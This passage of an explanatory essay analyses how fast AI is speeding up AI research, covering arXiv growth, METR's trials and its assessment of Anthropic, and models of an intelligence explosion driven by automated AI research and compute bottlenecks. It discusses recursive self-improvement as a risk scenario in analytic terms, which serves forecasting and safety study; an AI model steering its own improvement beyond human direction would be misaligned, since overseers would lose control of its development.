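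The paradox depends partly on evidence that research productivity is falling, which Fort and colleagues dispute. The argument also concerns scientists who use AI under today's incentives, and it is less convincing for AI systems that do the research themselves. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. Most people would call that progress, but OpenAI also released 722 mathematics papers in a single day, many of them hard to read, which is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan feared.

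### The cap on preprints

ArXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The first doubling took almost eight years and the second took about two. Annual growth rose from about 10 to 40 per cent, which put the latest figure about five years ahead of the old trend. People are writing papers at a faster-growing rate, but nobody knows how much of that acceleration reflects faster growth in findings.

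The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out a better policy. The biologist Prachee Avasthi objected that the number of papers entering the record would now depend on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science people are doing. Avasthi (2026) also notes that rejected papers count towards the limit.

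In October, submissions rose again to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Most scientists never write two papers in a month, so a per-author limit does little to reduce the total when many people each write slightly more.

### A jump or a shorter wait?

So far, better search has mostly turned up published results that had been overlooked. The solution to problem 1043 had been in print for 64 years before GPT-5 found it, and the solution to problem 515 had been in print for 41 years. Finding such results is worthwhile, but it has a limited effect on the pace of research.

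Suppose a field publishes 100 useful answers a year, and the people who need them find 90 immediately and the other ten twenty years later. Each year they learn 90 new answers and ten old ones, or 100 in total. Perfect search would give them the backlog of 200 answers all at once, a one-time jump equal to two years' progress. After that, they would again learn 100 answers a year, but without the delay. The rate would rise permanently only if researchers made good use of getting answers sooner, or of the time they no longer spent on problems already solved. If 5 per cent of all research accidentally repeats earlier work, ending the repetition would speed up a field by about 5 per cent.

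The strongest case for a feasibility threshold comes from searching data instead of papers. In 1983 Russell Doolittle and colleagues compared the protein made by a cancer-causing gene in a monkey virus with a computer database of known proteins. It closely matched a human growth factor, a protein that makes cells grow. The match was early evidence of how such genes cause cancer, and nobody could have found it by reading titles. But a second group published the same match in the same month, soon after part of the growth factor's sequence became known. The timing suggests that scientists had been waiting for the sequence and that the search was quick once they had it.

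Search may do more when a program can also check how the pieces it finds fit together. Howlett reports that in many of the Erdős cases, language models combined existing theorems into new or improved solutions, usually in conversation with a mathematician. Swanson combined the fish oil and Raynaud's papers in the same way. If the right combination is 1,025th on the list, that matters much less in mathematics than in medicine, because a proof assistant can do the checking.

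## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Nearly every step of AI research happens on a computer, unlike in biology or particle physics. A biologist who gets a good hypothesis from an AI system still has to breed mice to test it. An AI researcher's experiment is a program, and an AI agent (a language model that can operate a computer by itself) can write that program, run it, monitor it and read the result. Many of these experiments also have a quick numerical test. For example, an agent can see within hours whether a change in the training method lowers a small model's error rate, then try something else.

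A company that has trained a better AI model can immediately use it to help develop the next one, whereas a better microscope doesn't help much in building the next microscope.

AI research still has bottlenecks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) lists the steps that have to go right before a model improves. Researchers design a change, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch the bugs and fit the change into a main training run, and a failure at any step can hold up the rest. Experiments also need compute, which OpenAI expects to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Large training runs can take months, however quickly someone wrote the code. Researchers also have no quick test for which questions are worth a month on the company's computers.

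### Four quantities

People use the word "speed-up" for at least four different things, and the figures for 2026 vary widely depending on which one they mean.

| Quantity | What it measures | Figure from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code written | Code that each person adds to the company's programs | 8 times the old amount at Anthropic |
| Tasks completed | Share of tasks that agents finish without help | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI |
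| Labour uplift | How many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it | 2.5 by one estimate for Anthropic, 12 according to its staff |
| Research acceleration | How many times faster overall progress is than over a stated earlier period | About 2 at Anthropic |

These figures can differ without contradicting one another. The Kinect, for example, made motion sensing a hundred times cheaper but raised specialists' output by 9 per cent. Code is the easiest of the four to count, but only research acceleration shows whether AI research has changed pace.

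### Developers who felt faster

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, asked 16 experienced programmers to list tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR then chose at random which tasks the programmers could use AI for. They thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

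That result describes the tools of early 2025, which are out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have been a reason. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

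A few such tasks can make a large difference. Suppose a programmer has nine four-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4 per cent of the time, and one task that AI cuts from twenty hours to two. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 35 per cent of the programmer's time. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 4 per cent.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week has saved a week only if the dashboard was worth a week's work.

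Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### From eight times the code to faster progress

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The multiple had been 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold figure implies for labour uplift, stressing that some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. His simplest formula is

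labour uplift = (increase in code)^β

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa set β at a half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This formula uses a geometric mean of coding and other work. The choice of mean hardly matters here, though it made a very large difference in Benjamin Jones's model of research. With a harmonic mean, which Jones uses in his central case, the uplift is 2.75.

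The answer barely depends on how much other work limits researchers, because they can move their time around. If other work strongly limits them, they spend less time on code and have much more time for everything else, so the amount of code can rise eightfold only if coding has become about 23 times faster. If other work hardly limits them, they spend nearly all their time coding, and coding needs to be only about four times faster. The two effects almost cancel out when code has increased about 7.4-fold, so it is partly luck that they do so for an eightfold increase. The eightfold increase does rule out an absolute bottleneck, in which code is useless without a matching amount of other work, because researchers who divided their time sensibly would then have doubled their code at most.

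The result is much more sensitive to β. The uplift is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70 per cent.

The estimate also depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift to about 2. AI may also speed up routine code more than important code, and people write some programs only because AI has made them easy to write. Kwa settled on 2.5 as a reasonable estimate for the effect of coding agents alone.

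Labour is only one input to research. To get from labour uplift to the speed of research, Kwa used a formula suggested by the AI forecaster Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If only the labour term changes, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

The effect on the models themselves may be smaller still. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because companies train them with more compute. Suppose that better methods supplied 60 per cent of earlier progress and that training compute keeps growing at its old pace. If eight times as much code makes methods improve 1.77 times as fast, models improve 0.4 + 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.46 times as fast.

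### Which tasks agents finish

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's second account, reports that this had risen to $2,400 by November.

Running time and spending measure only the inputs to research. OpenAI also found that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company had also acquired much more compute, so agents don't account for all of the increase. Fewer researchers needed help with broken experiments, which is better evidence that agents had eased a bottleneck. Several teams that held office hours to help with these problems saw attendance fall, and one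 stopped holding them to work on other improvements.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

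The November figures count only tasks that agents finished without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. If each task were a series of steps and any mistake made the whole task fail, the error rate per step would have fallen by a little under half.

Results vary widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring mostly requires noticing when something has gone wrong, while inference code has to be both correct and very fast.

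These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. The rise from 23 to 46 per cent understates how much the agents improved if researchers gave them harder tasks as trust grew, and overstates it if researchers merely learned which tasks suit agents.

The figures imply a fairly modest labour uplift. If agents took over 46 per cent of researchers' present work and needed no supervision, the remaining 54 per cent would limit the uplift to a factor of 1.85, by Amdahl's law. Agents can raise the uplift further by doing useful work that nobody had time for, such as testing ideas that seemed too unpromising to justify a day's programming. But in August, high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what agents wrote, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

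### METR at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which lines of code and completed tasks do not show directly. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over those weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

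METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. This lets researchers compare models released years apart, even though the newer ones get nearly everything right on the old tests. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

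| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, because the index has no natural unit. Recent progress looks faster if the scale stretches the differences between hard tasks, just as AlexNet's lead in 2012 depended on how one plotted the error rate. Changing this assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that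 most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They relied partly on evidence the public cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

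Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR noted that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not supply the missing parts. Anthropic's agreement offers some reassurance but is not an independent check.

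### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. If models were improving 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have them improving about 1.7 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried many more of them.

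Doubling overall progress would require a much larger labour uplift. If methods supplied 60 per cent of earlier progress, they would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, that takes a labour uplift of about 2.7², or 7. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, makes a similar calculation and raises the result to perhaps 10, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's employees reported a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

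The match is weaker evidence than it looks. METR considered the polls, in which employees voted with emoji, very loose evidence. People in its earlier trial had misjudged even the direction of AI's effect, and those in its survey estimated a larger effect on speed than on value.

The code figures imply a smaller effect. Applying the same steps as before to Anthropic's multiples of 2.5, 5.8 and 8 gives an acceleration of about 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 in successive quarters, or 1.3 on average over the nine months to June 2026. This calculation leaves out any help that AI gave with work other than coding, which must have had some effect. It also ignores the months it can take for faster research to show up in a finished model. AI assistance of this size would explain only about a third of the extra speed in the main estimate. METR's 80 per cent refers to October, when agents were better, so it is not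 necessarily inconsistent with this result.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous AI writer, offered another explanation after METR published its results. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were still too poor to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

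Other measurements confirm that progress sped up before agents could have contributed much. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon used to double about every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports that it doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models, up to those of 2025. Annual growth therefore rose from about 3.3-fold to more than tenfold.

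The late arrival of reasoning training could explain why Anthropic's progress sped up when it did, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It can't be the full explanation if METR is right about October 2026, but the evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for that claim.

### A jump, a rate change or neither

A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend. That is a smaller jump than the transatlantic flight or the ballistic missile, and AI Impacts looked for leads of at least ten years.

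There may still have been a smaller jump. Among the models Anthropic has released, the trend seems to break at Mythos Preview, which is larger than the models before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models rule this out, because their scores kept rising faster than the old trend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well.

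So the data favour a faster rate of progress, probably 1.4 to 2 times the earlier rate, on tasks that are easy to specify and grade. It is less certain that the faster rate will last. The price of reading a genome, for example, fell much faster than usual for four years and then more slowly than before. Anthropic's faster progress had lasted only about a year when METR measured it. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

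The next few models should help show what caused the change. If Anthropic was mainly catching up on reasoning training, its scores should keep rising in a straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should get steeper with each generation. But the index may not show this clearly, because the best models already get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

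## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

AI research that becomes twice as fast won't necessarily keep getting faster. It would in an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1966, because better AI systems would produce still better ones, each sooner than the last. Other technologies also help improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design better chips, for example, but people still do much of the work and new chip factories take years to build, so that loop is slow.

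### The loop in three stages

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, an essay for the research group Forethought, breaks the loop into three stages:

1. A better model does more research labour, because it does each task better or because the company can run more copies of it.
2. More labour produces more total research effort. Effort also depends on compute for experiments, so doubling the labour may raise it by much less than double.
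3. More effort produces a better model.

The first stage could supply an enormous amount of labour once a model is as good as an expert researcher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The group includes Davidson and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

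The true number may be below the estimated range. The test dates from 2024, and OpenAI's median researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day, which buys far more than 500,000 tokens. But even a hundredth of the lowest estimate would be 20,000 expert researchers, and leading companies employ only thousands.

### The returns parameter

More labour doesn't guarantee faster progress, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Forecasters summarise the net effect with a returns parameter, r, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when research effort doubles.

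Suppose that machines do all the research, that compute never holds them up, and that each doubling of quality doubles the research effort. To keep progress steady, effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of quality. If r is 1.4, that factor is 1.64, so doubling the effort speeds up progress. If r is 0.7, the factor is 2.7, so progress slows even though effort doubles.

In a slightly simplified version of the equation that Chan and colleagues use,

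time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1−r)

They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from an estimate of how fast better software has recently made training more efficient.

| Doubling | r = 1.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 23.8 |
| All nine together | 17 months | 107 months |

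With r at 1.4, software becomes 512 times better in 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. With r at 0.7, the same improvement takes almost nine years.

If the first run continued forever, it would reach infinitely many doublings in less than 19 months. That is impossible, so r has to fall below 1 eventually, and nobody knows how far away that point is. The run also leaves out training time. Large training runs can last three months or more, and by the third doubling, each doubling takes less time than that. A company could keep improving one model between large training runs, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

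Even a fading loop could matter a lot. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that replacing human AI researchers with machines would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If progress became eight times as fast and r was 0.7, software quality would double ten times in 17 months before progress fell back to its old pace. Those doublings would otherwise have taken 45 months, so software would make a one-time jump of a little over two years' progress.

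The best available estimates of r are above 1, but they are uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. For two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, so they missed anyone who contributed from a neighbouring field.

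The estimates also come from years when compute was growing very fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from compute. On the other hand, they leave out most improvements developers make after a model's main training run. They also treat a smarter researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, though a million mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

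### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

These runs assume that machines do all the research, which they don't yet. If AI has doubled Anthropic's progress, Cotra puts the labour uplift at 4 to 9, and perhaps 10. The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- AI caused the whole doubling.
- Only the methods sped up, to 2 to 3 times their old pace, while training compute kept growing as before.
- Labour and compute for experiments matter equally in the search for better methods, so the uplift is the square of that speed-up.
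- Companies still hire people at about the old rate. As the easy ideas run out faster, AI has to add more and more labour just to hold the new pace, which raises the estimate to about 10.

An uplift of ten speeds up research much more than having ten times as many staff would, because people on large teams duplicate work and get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company.

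The first assumption is probably too strong. By METR's figures, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If methods used to supply 60 per cent of progress, they are now improving 2.2 times as fast, and the uplift is 4.7 before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

The third assumption matters more. With methods improving 2.5 times as fast, the uplift is 6.25 if labour counts for half, 9.9 if it counts for 40 per cent, and 21 if it counts for 30 per cent. So the more compute matters, the more labour AI must already be supplying to explain the same speed-up.

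All of these figures assume that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute. The average that Benjamin Jones uses for research tasks allows for a real limit. With just two inputs of equal weight, it becomes

speed of research = (½ × labour^θ + ½ × compute^θ)^(1/θ)

Labour and compute are expressed as multiples of their earlier trend levels. A lower θ means a tighter bottleneck. In the table, compute stays on its earlier trend.

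| θ | Highest possible speed | Labour uplift needed for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 6.3 |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 7.7 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 11 |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 14 |
| −1 | 2 times | Impossible |

If AI has made Anthropic's methods improve 2.5 times as fast, then compute cannot limit AI research as tightly as Jones's central value of −1 implies. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3. Even with an overall speed-up of 1.5, methods would be improving 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with every row of the table.

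Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The measured doubling doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. A large labour uplift is evidence for the first stage of the loop, but compounding also requires the other two.

### Is compute the limit?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that the second stage is the weak one. AI researchers need experimental results as well as ideas. Of the areas of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest progress in methods, each growing three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though Erdil and Barnett acknowledge it doesn't show how easily better ideas could replace them.

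If ideas can't easily replace experiments, a company with millions of AI researchers would soon need more chips. AI could speed up chip production only if the whole supply chain used it. Erdil and Barnett expect that with a θ of −0.4, the value economists found for American factories, the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient. They think an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely.

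Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck in AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When staff became 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, the companies raised their compute per employee by about 2.6 per cent. The elasticity of substitution is therefore well above 1, which means that labour and compute can largely replace each other.

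They then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute had become much cheaper, but the largest models had grown so quickly that each experiment cost more than before, even relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

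Whether an explosion is possible depends largely on which of these estimates is right. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible if returns to research are high enough. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

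Neither estimate is reliable, but the second has a particular problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments, which is one of the quantities whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

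Researchers need large experiments if results from small models don't hold in large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. One pointed out that some methods work only at large scale. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that could test only small models might have abandoned the idea.

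In March 2024, the interviewer asked the five to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. They guessed that 900 times as much labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, progress is already nearly twice as fast with far less than 900 times the labour, so their lowest guesses were probably too low.

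In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replies to Erdil and Barnett that economists estimate θ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while the loop would multiply labour by thousands. He adds that the data cover increases in the number of workers, not in how smart or fast they are. He also notes that AI researchers can test an idea on a much smaller model, and a factory that makes washing machines has no equivalent.

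His most interesting argument is that progress in methods hasn't slowed, even though the world can now run fewer experiments at close to the largest size than it could ten years ago. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which fewer of these experiments should mean slower progress. However, the growing size of the models may have made new methods possible, and a company with a fixed amount of compute would lose that source of progress.

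Davidson concluded that θ was most likely between −0.2 and 0, so compute would not matter much until late in an explosion. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, within a year, software improvements alone would match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

Compute could stop the acceleration even without a hard limit. Suppose the estimates of r measure what happens when labour and compute grow together, and that each counts for half, as Cotra assumes. Doubling labour alone then multiplies total effort by only 1.41. The loop then speeds up only if r is above 2, and all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are below that. Davidson thinks the returns are comfortably high enough if there is no hard limit, so he must expect the factors these estimates omit, such as smarter researchers, to outweigh their overstatement of labour's contribution.

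### Slow and fast companies

Nobody can run a company with millions of AI researchers to see what happens, so Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* starts with an imaginary company that is worse than today's. All three imaginary companies in the paper have the same total compute.

| Company | Time to work | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
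| SlowCorp | One week | 800 | None above today's median |
| NormalCorp | One year | 4,000 | A mixture, as now |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, thinks NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. If losing so much labour slows research tenfold, gaining at least as much should speed it up by a similar factor, and he guesses that AutomatedCorp's research would go about 20 times as fast.

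The comparison is a good test of whether someone's views are consistent, but a person can reasonably expect SlowCorp to do terribly and AutomatedCorp to do only fairly well. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would suffer badly with a hundredth of its usual water but gain little from a hundred times as much. The formula gives the same pattern when θ is −0.4. If we count only hours and staff numbers, SlowCorp has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour and achieves 1/57 as much, while AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times NormalCorp's labour and achieves only five times as much.

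Greenblatt doubts that today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping. Compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, and it never became useless for lack of people. But researchers had twelve years to adapt to that growth. SlowCorp would have to use a year's compute in one week with working habits suited to a much longer schedule, so part of its failure would come from the sudden change. AutomatedCorp would also need to reorganise, but its staff would have 50 years to do it.

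### What the 2026 measurements change

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Davidson went back through the three stages.

He changed his mind most about the first stage, which he now thinks is much stronger than he had believed. Anthropic's models had gained about two years' worth of progress by the earlier standard, and he would have expected that to yield far less extra research labour.

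Davidson changed his view of the second stage only slightly. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless compute speeds up too. But it is little evidence about the limits he finds more plausible, which are at several times today's pace. With θ at −0.4, for example, a company whose methods improve 2.5 times as fast is still at less than half of the maximum speed. The doubling also doesn't show what would happen if the largest training runs stopped growing. Davidson treats METR's failure to find an obvious bottleneck over the next year as only slight evidence on this point.

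Davidson had at first drawn a stronger conclusion, writing on 12 November that the data ruled out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. By 18 November he wrote only that the data counted against the most extreme bottleneck view. The later wording fits the evidence better, given how uncertain METR's estimate is.

He also became a little more optimistic about the third stage, since part of the acceleration apparently came from progress getting easier. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI supplied much of the labour should raise their estimate of this stage further, because something must have caused the speed-up, unless Anthropic hired faster or got more compute for experiments. Another exception is if Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training. In that case, it found many easy improvements that will eventually run out, and the returns to later research could be as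 low as before.

Davidson concludes that the new evidence favours accelerating progress but isn't overwhelming, and that it "could still go either way".

### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute came up as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

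Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had watched from the inside as earlier objections failed. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. One interviewee said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Interviewees who knew researchers in China, Germany and Britain described more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley.

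The sample can't show how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited others through personal contacts. The interviews took place before Anthropic's progress sped up, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had given it a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance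 that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They used several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on automation gives late 2027. Chan and colleagues report that, by those figures, AI finished 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Extending the labour uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028.

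The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's main model and is the least reliable. In August, even under the most aggressive version of that model, there was less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. That is a sensible way to update a basically sound model, but one that missed so badly may have deeper faults. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason for the miss but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the forecast date moved later.

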